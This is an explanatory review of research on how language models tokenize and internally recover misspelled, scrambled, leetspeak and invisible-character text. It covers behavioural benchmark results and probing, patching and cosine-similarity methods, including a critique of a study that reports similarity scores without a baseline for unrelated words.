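# How Language Models Internally Recover the Meaning of Misspelled, Scrambled and Leetspeak Words

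## How altered spelling reaches a language model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the input text into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. The network receives only these tokens, not the letters in them. A misspelled word that looks nearly right to a person therefore reaches the network as a different set of tokens, often sharing none with the correct spelling.

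Adding one letter to a word can change how a tokenizer splits it. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) gave models short dictionary definitions, such as "a young swan", and had them supply the word ("cygnet"). The tokenizer encodes "young" as one token, but a stray "e" turns the word into "youneg", which it splits into "you" and "neg". Neither token is related to youth, and "you" is a common word with its own meaning.

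Models often still give the right answer. The network may rebuild something equivalent to "young" from the two pieces, or it may answer without the word because "swan" and the rest of the definition are enough. Researchers examine the network's internals because the right answer alone doesn't show which of these happened.

### From text to tokens

Most current models split text into tokens using byte-pair encoding. As Zheng, Liu and colleagues explain in *Broken Tokens?* (2025), the tokenizer's makers start with a large body of text split into bytes (an English letter is one byte). They repeatedly merge the most frequent pair of neighbouring units into a new token and add it to the vocabulary. To encode new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order, so the same text always gives the same tokens, called its canonical tokenization.

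Frequent strings end up as single tokens, while rare strings, including most misspellings, stay in pieces. But Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) point out in *TokSuite* that a tokenizer built from web text full of "teh" may well have a token for it. They also compared how tokenizers split "doctro", a misspelling of "doctor". It becomes "doc" and "tro" in one tokenizer, "doct" and "ro" in GPT-4o's, and "do", "ct" and "ro" in Llama 3.2's. The ByT5 tokenizer works on single bytes, so the misspelling only swaps the last two of the word's six bytes.

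In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) corrupted texts by either replacing random characters or deleting whole words, then counted the token edits separating each result from the original. At the same rate of corruption, character changes caused 4 to 10 times as many token edits. Deleting a word removes only that word's tokens, whereas changing one character makes the tokenizer split the whole word again. How many pieces the word breaks into depends on the tokenizer, so a finding about one model's response to typos may not apply to a model with a different vocabulary.

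The number of disturbed tokens is still an imperfect measure of the harm done. Tao and colleagues found that, at equal token disturbance, removing a content word shifts a model's representation of the text more than respelling one does, so some information about the word evidently survives respelling. Other errors do harm without breaking a word into fragments. "Weak" is a valid token, but when Altıntaş and colleagues substituted it for "week" in a question about the number of days in a week, 6 of their 14 models answered incorrectly.

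### What the network does with the tokens

Every token has a number that identifies a row in a table of vectors. That row, called the token's embedding, is a long list of numbers learned in training, and it is the network's starting point for the token. "Young" has its own embedding, but "youneg" is split into "you" and "neg", so the network starts from the embeddings of those two tokens instead.

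The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. The vector at one token position after a given layer is a hidden state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, give the standard scheme for a layer ℓ (leaving out some rescaling):

h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + feed-forward(h′(ℓ))

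Each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so the state at "neg" after any layer is the embedding of "neg" plus everything the layers have added so far. If the network recovers "young", some component must add a vector that identifies "young", and perhaps another that cancels what remains of the "neg" embedding.

Attention is one of two kinds of component that add to the state at each position, and it moves information between positions. Each layer has many attention heads working in parallel. For every position, each head computes how much weight to give the others, then adds a weighted mixture of their information. In models that generate text from left to right, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The state at "you" therefore cannot include information from the "neg" that follows. The state at "neg" can draw on both pieces, so most studies look for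 the recovered word at the last token of the altered one.

The feed-forward network (also called an MLP) processes each position separately. It expands the hidden state into a much longer vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and compresses the result back to the original size. Researchers call each entry in the long vector a neuron. Feed-forward networks often store facts and associations.

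This division of labour suggests that attention might gather the fragments at the last position, where a feed-forward network uses them to produce the word. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, propose this account for long words such as "unhappiness", which one tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". Researchers call this merging detokenization. A correctly spelled long word is an easier case than a typo, though, because its fragments spell the word when joined.

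After the last layer, the network compares the final hidden state with another table of vectors, one for each vocabulary item, and turns the matches into probabilities for the next token. The state at "neg" therefore has to represent the current word and, towards the end of the stack, a prediction of what follows. If a trace of "young" fades in late layers, the prediction may simply have replaced it.

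### What each kind of alteration destroys

People use "misspelled" for changes that have little in common from the network's side. Here are the main ones, applied to a single word.

| Alteration | "doctor" becomes | Letters of the clean word | Their order | To a human reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | docktor | all there, one extra | kept | slightly wrong |
| Deletion | docor | one missing | kept | slightly wrong |
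| Substitution | doctpr | one replaced | kept | slightly wrong |
| Swap | doctro | all there | two exchanged | slightly wrong |
| Scrambling | rtcodo | all there | lost | nearly unreadable |
| Leetspeak | d0ct0r | some replaced by digits or symbols | kept | readable with practice |
| Look-alike letters | doctor, with a Cyrillic "o" | some replaced by foreign characters | kept | unchanged |
| Invisible characters | doctor, with hidden characters inside | all there, noise in between | kept | unchanged |
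| Unusual split | doctor, fed in as "do" and "ctor" | all there | kept | unchanged |

The first four rows are typos, which studies define quite differently. Tsuji and colleagues insert a single random letter or digit into a word. Kaplan and colleagues insert a character, delete one or swap two neighbours. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, apply a deletion, a replacement, a swap and an insertion to the same word, one after the other. For example, "world" becomes "w0adl" after dropping the "r", replacing the "o" with a zero, swapping the "l" and the "d", and inserting an "a". A model that copes with "youneg" may fail on "w0adl", so scores on "typos" from different studies are not directly comparable.

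Scrambling keeps all the letters of a word but changes their order. In the version that Zhuo and colleagues use, even the first and last letters move, so "world" can become "rodlw". The tokenizer often splits a scrambled word into fragments from its vocabulary rather than only single letters. For example, "apepl", for "apple", may become "ap", "e" and "pl". To recover the word, a network would need to have learned which letters each fragment contains, and then find a word that uses all of them. Sometimes more than one word fits. "From" and "form" can be scrambled into the same string, and only the surrounding words can show which was meant.

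Leetspeak replaces some letters with characters of similar shape and leaves the rest in place. A reader can see that "3" resembles "E", but a text model receives only tokens, so it can connect the two only through what it learned from text. Tokenizers also tend to have special rules for digits. GPT-4's tokenizer groups digits in threes, so it splits "1337", which is leetspeak for "leet", into "133" and "7", while other tokenizers separate every digit. The same kinds of substitution also arise by accident. Altıntaş and colleagues include scanning errors that turn "O" into "0" and "I" into "1".

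Readers don't notice when a letter is replaced with a look-alike from another script. A Cyrillic "а" and a Latin "a" can look identical on screen, but they have different codes in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, and the tokenizer works from the codes. Invisible characters also change the codes without changing what the reader sees. Zhuo and colleagues put one to three of them after every visible character, so that "the" becomes a "t", an "h" and an "e" with meaningless tokens in between. The letters are all still there in order, but the model has to ignore noise that can outnumber them three to one.

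Some alterations are undone before the text reaches the network. Unicode has decorative letters, such as circled or double-struck ones, and a step called normalization can turn them back into plain letters before the text becomes tokens. Among the 14 tokenizers that Altıntaş and colleagues tested, XGLM's does this. A model with such a tokenizer may look robust to decorative text even though its network received only plain letters.

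### Split words are not misspelled words

A large share of the research concerns only the last row of the table, where the text is correct but split into tokens in an unusual way. The same vocabulary can split any text in many ways. For example, "cat" can be one token, "c" and "at", or three single letters. The number of possible splits grows exponentially with the length of the text. The tokenizer would never produce the unusual ones, but an experimenter can bypass it and feed them to the model directly. Zheng and colleagues test random splits that are finer than the canonical one, and character-level tokenization, in which every character is its own token.

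Splitting a correctly spelled word into different tokens lets researchers study the effect of segmentation on its own. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, stress that a new split leaves the text the same byte for byte, so any change in the network's behaviour must come from the segmentation. A typo changes the text and usually the segmentation too. However, a split word is an easier problem than a misspelled one. The network only has to join "y" and "oung" to get "young", but if it receives "you" and "neg", it also has to correct the spelling. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, analyse in detail how models rebuild words from single characters, but the characters always spell the word correctly. Their results are therefore good evidence of how models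 join pieces, but provide little evidence of how they correct misspellings.

A few studies test both words with typos and correctly spelled words that are artificially split into tokens. Kaplan and colleagues measure the two separately, splitting "cats" into "ca" and "ts", for example. Tsuji and colleagues use the split words as a control. For each typo, they also give the model the correct word cut into the same number of tokens. For example, they match "youneg", which is tokenized as "you" and "neg", with "young" cut into "y" and "oung". A component that responds to the typo but not to the matching split is responding to the misspelling itself.

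### Three meanings of "the same representation"

The claim that a model represents "youneg" the same way as "young" can mean any of three things, each of which requires different evidence.

Recovering a word's meaning can mean that the model's hidden state for the altered word points in nearly the same direction as its hidden state for the clean word. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

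It can also be a claim about readability, that the altered word's hidden state contains enough information to identify the word as "young". One way to check is the logit lens, which takes a hidden state from the middle of the network and finds the vocabulary items whose vectors match it best. It was originally used to track how the next-token prediction develops. Kaplan and colleagues wanted to identify the current word, so they compared hidden states with the input embeddings instead. This works only for words that have their own token, because other words have no single vector to match. Another way is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from hidden states, such as which word was intended or whether it contained a typo.

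The claim that a model has recovered a word can also mean that the later layers use the state for "youneg" as they would use the state for "young". To test this, the experimenter changes a hidden state during a run and observes the effect on the output. Yang and colleagues remove information from the hidden state h. They subtract the part that lies along w, the vector for the clean word, which gives h − ⟨h, w⟩w (for a w of length 1), and check whether the model's answers get worse. Activation patching instead copies a state from one run into another. In the swan example, one could copy the state at "neg" in the altered prompt over the state at "young" in the clean prompt. If the model still outputs "cygnet", but gets the answer wrong when given an unrelated word's state, then the later layers can use the altered state in place of the clean one.

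A study can establish any one of these without the others, as geometry and readability illustrate. If every hidden state at some layer is the sum of a part common to all words, of length 10, and a part specific to the word, of length 1, and all these parts are perpendicular to one another, then two unrelated words have a cosine similarity of 100/101, or 0.99. A high score therefore can't be interpreted without the score for unrelated words. If instead the altered word's state is the clean word's state plus a perpendicular remainder three times as long, their cosine similarity is only 0.32, but a probe that measures along the clean word's direction gives the same reading for both.

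A probe may find information that the model never uses. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, calls this disconnect between the probe and the original model a main limitation. Yang and colleagues accept that being able to decode a word from a hidden state does not show that the word matters to the computation, so they went on to remove the word.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a network trained to count objects in simple images and found mismatches in both directions between what a probe could read and what affected the network's answer. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from the states at the objects' positions with over 90% accuracy, but patching those states changed nothing. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly at the same positions, but patching them could flip the answer. The result comes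 from one small image model, so it shows that the mismatch can happen, not that it is common in language models. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks hidden states down into many simpler features and reports a related result. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output changed the output far more often than removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe.

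Interventions also have limits. Barez and colleagues warn that a model may have been using a piece of information even if it performs just as well after an experimenter removes it, because networks often hold the same information in several places. Removal can also take out more than intended, so a drop in performance may come from losing something else. Even a precise removal tests only part of the claim about use. It can show that the model needs the trace of "young" in the altered state, but testing whether that state would work in place of the clean word's state requires patching.

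## Behavioural tests: how much altered text models understand

The simplest test of recovery is to alter the spelling of a question and check whether the answer is still right. Psychologists tested people this way long before anyone tested language models. Both usually find text with wrong letters harder to understand than text with misplaced ones.

### Human readers

In September 2003 a jumbled text spread across the internet, citing Cambridge University for the claim that the order of letters in a word doesn't matter as long as the first and last stay in place. A researcher at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge traced the idea to a 1976 doctoral thesis from Nottingham and explained why the text was so easy to read. Words of two or three letters can't change under this rule, so 8 of the 15 words in one of its sentences were intact. Many of the others only had neighbouring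 letters swapped. The rule also allows "manslaughter" to become "magltheuansr", which few people can read quickly.

In *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) measured how much jumbled letters slow reading. An eye tracker recorded thirty students as they read 80 sentences in which about 40% of the words had letters swapped. The students read normal text at 255 words a minute. Swaps inside the word slowed them to 227 (11% slower), swaps at the end to 189 (26%) and swaps at the beginning to 163 (36%). They still answered comprehension questions accurately, though half of them said they hadn't understood a few words.

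Replacing letters slows human readers much more than scrambling them. Rayner and colleagues cite a 1975 experiment in which reading time doubled when similar-looking letters replaced inner ones ("pncblem" for "problem"). It tripled with dissimilar letters ("prkylem") and quadrupled when the dissimilar letters were at the beginning of the word ("fyoblem"). They conclude that people need a word's actual letters and can't rely on context alone.

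Jumbling a word's inner letters changes only their order, and the letters themselves are usually enough to identify the word. Sperduti (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, proposes that few English words become identical when the order of their inner letters is ignored. Those that do, such as "form" and "from", tend to occur in contexts different enough to tell them apart easily. Sperduti also trained versions of BERT, an older language model, from scratch on either clean or jumbled Wikipedia text, and found that jumbling reduced performance less than expected.

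### GPT-4 and scrambled text

Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) tested large language models in *Unnatural Error Correction*. They scrambled sentences from news stories published between March and August 2023, which the models were unlikely to have memorised, and asked the models to restore the originals. They measured the recovery rate, the share of the character differences between the scrambled and clean sentences that the model removed.

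When the first and last letters of each word stayed in place and the prompt included three worked examples, GPT-4 scored 97%, GPT-3.5-turbo 90% and Llama-2-70b 75%. With all letters scrambled, GPT-4 still scored 96%, but GPT-3.5-turbo fell to 73%. Llama-2-70b scored below zero, meaning its reconstructions were further from the clean sentences than the scrambled versions were.

In another test, the models answered multiple-choice questions about the scrambled text. Some of these are answerable by guesswork or general knowledge, so Cao and colleagues also measured accuracy with random letters in place of the real ones, and used it as a floor:

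relative performance = (accuracy on scrambled text − floor) / (accuracy on clean text − floor)

GPT-4 scored 87.8% with every word scrambled. This score excludes what the model could answer without reading the text, so it is good evidence that GPT-4 identified at least some of the words.

On the rewriting task, keeping a word's first letter helped models more than keeping its last, as it does for people. Cao and colleagues also trained Llama-2-13b on Wikipedia text containing either scrambled words or simulated typos. Both versions got better at unscrambling, and the typo-trained version did about as well as the scramble-trained one when the first and last letters stayed in place. Ordinary misspellings in training data may therefore explain part of this ability.

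### Shuffling, typos and invisible characters

By 2025, GPT-4 was no longer exceptional at understanding altered text. Zhuo and colleagues tested Qwen3, DeepSeek and Llama models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. They altered between 30% and 100% of the words made up only of three or more English letters, leaving digits and the instructions before each problem unchanged. In a separate test, they inserted invisible characters throughout the text.

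Some of the models have a thinking mode, in which they write out long reasoning before the answer. With thinking off, they usually still show some working in the answer. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | Thinking | Clean | All words shuffled | Four typo edits in all words | One invisible character per visible one | Three per visible one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | on | 94.4 | 90.4 | 16.0 | 88.5 | 70.6 |
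| DeepSeek-V3.1 | off | 96.3 | 82.6 | 11.9 | 82.2 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | on | 96.4 | 58.0 | 6.6 | 79.8 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | off | 94.8 | 71.6 | 3.3 | 66.3 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | on | 95.6 | 38.4 | 2.7 | 57.5 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | off | 94.1 | 40.7 | 1.1 | 43.4 | 2.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | none | 93.6 | 35.8 | 6.9 | 10.0 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | off | 59.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix because its main text mixes thinking and non-thinking scores. In the main text, Zhuo and colleagues report that Qwen3-30B scores 61.6% for typos in 30% of words and 81.5% for shuffling 30% of words. Both are thinking-mode scores, and without thinking the model scores 48.2% and 71.6%. The main text also lists 57.5% for three invisible characters, but that is the thinking-mode score for one invisible character.

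Every model in the table performs at least as well on shuffled words as on words with typos, and most perform far better, even though shuffling looks more destructive to a human reader. A shuffled word is an anagram, and a long one often has only one solution. The four typo edits, however, destroy some of the letters. They leave "the" with only its "t" or its "e", plus two wrong letters. No reader could identify the word from that, and the context doesn't help because every eligible word is equally damaged. Tests of the single edits are consistent with this explanation. None of them cut Qwen3-30B's performance by more than 40%. Deletion did the most harm and insertion, which removes nothing, did the least.

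Zhuo and colleagues suggest another reason. The models use rotary position embedding, which encodes nearby token positions similarly, so attention may be able to treat the pieces of a shuffled word as a set. The researchers didn't test this idea. It also can't explain why some models are much better at shuffled text than others, since Qwen3 and Llama both encode positions this way.

When every eligible word is shuffled, hardly any clean context remains, so a model that solves the problem must have identified many words from their letters, unless it recognised the problem from its training data. The 40.7% may also hold only for short texts. When Zhuo and colleagues put an irrelevant story before each problem, Qwen3-30B did slightly better than without the story when 30% to 70% of words were shuffled, but its accuracy fell to about 1% when all words were shuffled. They describe the model as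 robust to longer shuffled text and don't explain this result, which could be an error in the run.

Larger models generally did better, but with one invisible character after each visible one, Qwen3-14B solved 11.7% of problems and the smaller Qwen3-8B solved 18.8%. Qwen3-30B solved 67.1% of problems when the same invisible character appeared throughout, but only about 2% when the characters came from the full set of 256. A model can apparently learn to skip a repeated character, but has less of a pattern to learn when the characters vary.

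Zhuo and colleagues also replaced the invisible characters with a visible "A". Qwen3-30B's accuracy was 3.2% with one "A" after each character, lower than with two. The tokenizer often merged a single "A" with a neighbouring letter into one token. When the researchers forced every character into its own token, one "A" no longer hurt accuracy more than two, so a wrong letter is evidently harder for the model to ignore when it shares a token with a correct one.

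### Unusual splits do much less harm

To test the effect of tokenization alone, Zhuo and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B the clean problems with one character per token. Its accuracy fell only from 94.1% to 91.4%. It scored 93.5% when each word was cut at a random point and the halves were tokenized separately. The model can therefore join fragments well, and fragmentation by itself explains little of the fall to 40.7% under shuffling. Small models are worse at joining fragments, and Qwen3-0.6B fell from 58.9% to 24.0% with character-level tokenization.

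Zheng and colleagues found the same tolerance across 20 benchmarks. The table shows the average share of normal performance that each of three models kept.

| Model | Random split | Character-level tokenization |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Splitting text into tokens in an unusual way can even improve a model's accuracy. When Zheng and colleagues grouped digits in threes from the right, as people do with commas, instead of from the left, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

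They then looked for the stage of training that produces this tolerance. A base model, trained only to continue text, did badly when given instructions one character per token. One reply began "I aam glade tio hear", and at best 32% of the words in such replies were common English words. The problem largely disappeared after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model trains on example instructions and responses. This improvement depended on the format of the examples. When Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model with a template separating instruction from response, 79% of the words in its replies were common English words, compared with 7% without the template.

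Base models can read text split in this way. Zheng and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to repeat unusually split words, correcting any typos. The base version succeeded 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 92.0%. They also showed each version an unusually split word beside a real misspelling and asked which was misspelled. The base version was right 48.2% of the time and the tuned version 55.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

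Their explanation is that both versions recognise the words but treat the split text as full of typos. The base model continues in the same style, while the tuned model learned to reply fluently whatever the instruction looks like. If so, word recovery develops during pretraining, and fine-tuning mainly changes what the model writes afterwards. Jain and colleagues followed OLMo-2 7B through training on a coding benchmark and saw its scores on unusually split prompts rise gradually in pretraining, then sharply at supervised fine-tuning. Its scores on normal prompts rose in the same way, so part of the jump comes from the model getting better at the task.

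### Typos at everyday rates

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, built a typo generator that imitates real typing. It uses the keyboard layout of each of 12 languages, replaces letters with those on neighbouring keys, and swaps adjacent letters only when different hands type them. It does not alter numbers, whether written as digits or words. They tested 18 models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families with 10, 40 or 70 typos per 100 words.

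The harm depended on the task. At the lowest rate, Qwen models were almost unaffected when judging whether one sentence follows from another. On a multilingual version of GSM8K, their accuracy fell from about 40% on clean text to about 27% at the highest rate. The pattern was the same on harder competition problems from 2025 and 2026, which the models are less likely to have memorised.

With ten typos per 100 words, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its average score and the largest lost 3.7%, but size made no consistent difference for Qwen. Losses also differed by language, with Qwen losing 5.6% in English and 17.5% in Bengali. Korean typos also lower the accuracy of larger models such as Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B, according to *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026).

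Instruction tuning raised scores on clean text but didn't reduce the drop caused by typos. This is compatible with Zheng and colleagues' findings, since they measured how fluently models wrote, while Zhao and colleagues measured how often models answered correctly.

Models handled realistic typos better than random ones. At 70 typos per 100 words, a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters scored 38.8% on the multilingual maths problems with keyboard-based typos and 12.0% with random edits. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because models have seen similar typing errors in pretraining. If the random edits damaged numbers in the problems, that may explain part of the gap.

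High accuracy on clean text is a poor predictor of how well a model handles typos. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compares 41 models at sorting user requests by purpose. Typos lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which had the highest accuracy on clean text (71.8%), lost nearly nine times as many points. The comparison used a single random set of typos, so another set might give a different ratio.

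More recent models have the same weakness. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, changed one character in 10% of the words across four benchmarks. When they replaced a letter with one from a neighbouring key, GPT-5.4's average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5%. The drop was larger at a high reasoning setting, from 90.5% to 75.8%. Inserting fillers such as "um" into the prompt hardly affected the open models, so extra length doesn't explain the drop.

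A few typos can do so much harm partly because some of them change numbers. Zhu and colleagues found that most failures on GSM8K involved damaged numbers. Swapping the digits of 48, for example, gives 84, a valid number that nobody could correct from context. Swaps lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on GSM8K from 84.5% to 56.9%, and neighbouring-key errors lowered it to 70.6%. These large losses need careful interpretation, because failures caused by changed numbers are weak evidence about whether a model can recover words.

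### Open rewriting and silent recovery

A model that writes before it answers can produce a clean copy of the text and work from that, so a correct answer doesn't show whether it recovered the meaning internally. When Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4 a scrambled maths problem, it began by rewriting the question "with the words unscrambled".

Zhuo and colleagues measured how often Qwen3-30B writes out a clean version of the problem when it answers GSM8K questions with thinking off. They had the model classify its own responses by whether they contained a correct clean version, a flawed one or none.

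| Alteration | Correct rewrite | Flawed rewrite | No rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of words shuffled | 86.0% | 13.6% | 0.4% |
| All words shuffled | 47.7% | 52.0% | 0.3% |
| Four typo edits in 30% of words | 67.3% | 30.1% | 2.6% |
| Four typo edits in all words | 16.2% | 45.6% | 38.2% |
| One invisible character per visible one | 22.4% | 44.9% | 32.7% |

The model almost always rewrote shuffled problems, so its 40.7% score isn't by itself evidence of silent recovery. Zhuo and colleagues therefore told the model not to rewrite. With all words shuffled, it still solved 35.0% of the problems, about the same as when they required it to rewrite (34.5%). With 70% of words shuffled, rewriting helped, raising the score from 43.1% to 51.8%, but the model could solve most of the same number of problems without it.

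This test is imperfect because a model can obey the instruction not to restate the problem and still write correctly spelled words as it works. If it goes straight to "the robe needs 2 bolts of blue fiber", it has recovered the important words in its visible output.

For invisible characters, rewriting seems to matter more. Responses with a correct rewrite reached the right answer 93% of the time, compared with 28% for a flawed rewrite and 33% for none. However, a problem that is easy to read is probably also easier to rewrite and to solve. Telling the model to remove the noise raised its accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%, and giving it a worked example instead raised it to 78.8%. The instruction also revealed that the text contained meaningless characters, which could have helped on its own. Zhu and colleagues found that correcting the text first, either with a spell-checker or by asking the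 model to repair it, did not consistently restore accuracy.

The better evidence for silent recovery comes from tests where the model can't rewrite the text before answering. In Cao and colleagues' question-answering test, the prompt ended with "the answer is", and in their examples GPT-4 named an option immediately. It must have recovered enough of the scrambled text internally to choose between the options, though it might have needed only a few key words. Zhuo and colleagues found similar evidence with correctly spelled text that was tokenized character by character. Models solved nearly as many problems as usual without mentioning the strange tokens or trying to rebuild the text.

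Even open rewriting depends on an internal step. When Qwen3-30B rewrote "the" from letters mixed with invisible characters, it produced the whole word as one token instead of spelling it out, even after Zhuo and colleagues gave it an example written one character per token. The network must therefore have identified the word before writing any of it. It could have done this while processing the altered word, or only later, when it attended to the fragments to write the clean copy. The output is the same either way, so determining when it happened requires examining the hidden states.

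## Similarity studies: does the altered word reach the clean word's vector?

To find out when a model recovers an altered word, researchers can run the model on the same sentence twice, once with the clean word and once with the altered one, and compare the hidden states layer by layer. If the model rebuilds the word during processing, the two states should start far apart and then converge.

In *Word Form Matters*, Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared the internal states of scrambled words with those of the clean words in Llama models. The states became more similar in later layers, and removing the rest of the sentence hardly changed the similarity scores. They conclude that models recover scrambled words mainly from the letters and make little use of context. The first result is hard to interpret without knowing how similar the states of two unrelated words would be. The second comes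 from long words, which rarely need context to identify.

### The experiment

Wei and colleagues took the sentences from SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia passages. They chose target words of at least ten letters that the tokenizer encodes as a single token, so each clean word has one vector to compare with. Of 20,000 samples, 7,556 met their requirements.

They scrambled each word to five degrees, always leaving the first and last letters in place:

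scramble ratio = shuffled letters / all inner letters

To scramble a word, they shuffle a continuous block of its inner letters. "Relationship" has ten inner letters, so at a ratio of 0.5 they shuffle five of them. Shuffling the block "onshi" into "niosh" gives "relatinioshp". At a ratio of 1 they shuffle all ten, and the word could become "rhtnialoseip".

They also varied how much of the sentence the model could use:

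context integrity = context words kept / all context words

Wei and colleagues replaced each missing word with an underscore, because deleting words would have changed the sentence's length and grammar. They set both quantities to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and ran all 25 combinations on instruction-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters.

They call their measure SemRecScore, short for Semantic Reconstruction Score. At layer ℓ it is

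SemRecScore(ℓ) = x_o(ℓ) · x_s(ℓ) / (‖x_o(ℓ)‖ ‖x_s(ℓ)‖)

where x_o is the hidden state at the clean word's token and x_s is the hidden state at the last token of the scrambled word. This is the ordinary cosine similarity.

### Scores rise with depth

At layer 0, before any processing, the vector of the scrambled word's last token is unrelated to the clean word's vector, even when the scrambling is light. The similarity score then rises through the layers, and rises more for lightly scrambled words. Wei and colleagues describe words with a scramble ratio of 0.25 as almost perfectly reconstructed by the last layer, while fully scrambled words reach a score of only about 0.5.

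These descriptions aren't quite consistent. Wei and colleagues also say that full scrambling scores 30% below light scrambling. If full scrambling scores 0.5, light scrambling should score about 0.7 or 0.8, which is high but well short of 1.

In the 1B and 3B models, the score keeps rising to the end of the network. In the 70B model, it levels off in the second half, and for heavily scrambled words it declines in the late layers. Wei and colleagues suggest that larger models come to treat such words as unrelated to the originals. Scrambling and context had the same general effects in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-32B.

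### Unrelated words can have similar vectors too

A component shared by all word vectors can make unrelated words look similar. For example, two perpendicular vectors of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0. Adding the same vector of length 3, perpendicular to both, raises their similarity to 0.9, because their dot product becomes 9 and each now has length √10.

In general, if the part common to all words has length m and the part specific to each word has length d, two unrelated words have a similarity of

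b = m² / (m² + d²)

This is the baseline that any pair of words reaches. If r is the cosine similarity between the word-specific parts of the clean and altered words, the measured score is

score = b + (1 − b) r, so r = (score − b) / (1 − b)

Cao and colleagues corrected their multiple-choice results for guessing in the same way.

Word vectors in language models do have a large common part, a property called anisotropy. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) found that the average similarity between random words in GPT-2 is about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) compares the typical distance of a word vector from the average vector with the average vector's length. In GPT-2, the distance is about 0.8 times the length in the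 early and middle layers and 0.3 times in the last. Taking these as d and m, the formula gives baselines of 0.61 and 0.92, close to Ethayarajh's figures. For the deeper layers of Gemma-2, where the ratio is 0.6 to 0.7, it gives about 0.7.

Llama's baseline may be lower. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports an average similarity of about 0.2 between the final states of different prompts in Llama and Mistral models, compared with 0.8 in Pythia. But these averages leave out the last layer, where Wei and colleagues take their main scores. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measured the similarity of randomly sampled words in two older Llama models. The similarity jumped in the second layer, fell back, stayed fairly stable through the middle layers and rose again towards the end. Some of the rise in SemRecScore might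 therefore appear for any two words.

Wei and colleagues report similarity only between each scrambled word and its clean version, not between unrelated words. The table shows how much this omission matters by giving the similarity of the word-specific parts for different baselines.

| Baseline for unrelated words | Score of 0.5 (full scrambling) | Score of 0.8 (light scrambling) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
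| 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.60 |

The result for light scrambling is fairly reliable. The common part is the same at every degree of scrambling, so it can't explain why lightly scrambled words score higher than fully scrambled ones. The baseline is also unlikely to be far above 0.5, because if it were, fully scrambled words would resemble their clean versions less than unrelated words do. But if the baseline is close to 0.5, the score for full scrambling is not evidence of recovery.

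A baseline from random words in different sentences would probably be too low, because the clean and scrambled words follow the same text and their states also share information about it. The fairest baseline would put an unrelated long word in the same place in the same sentence and scramble it to the same degree.

Researchers often subtract the average vector from every state before computing similarities. This removes the part they share, but it isn't a complete solution. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) examines a model's vectors for 169 demographic groups, which have a median similarity of 0.9. Subtracting the average raised the overall correlation between vector similarity and survey data from 0.185 to 0.301, but lowered the correlation among groups of the same type, the comparisons that mattered for the study.

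A few dimensions can also dominate the cosine similarity between vectors. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found that in one layer, one of the 768 dimensions contributed 88% of the average similarity between random tokens. In such a layer, two words may have a high cosine similarity almost entirely because their values in that dimension are similar.

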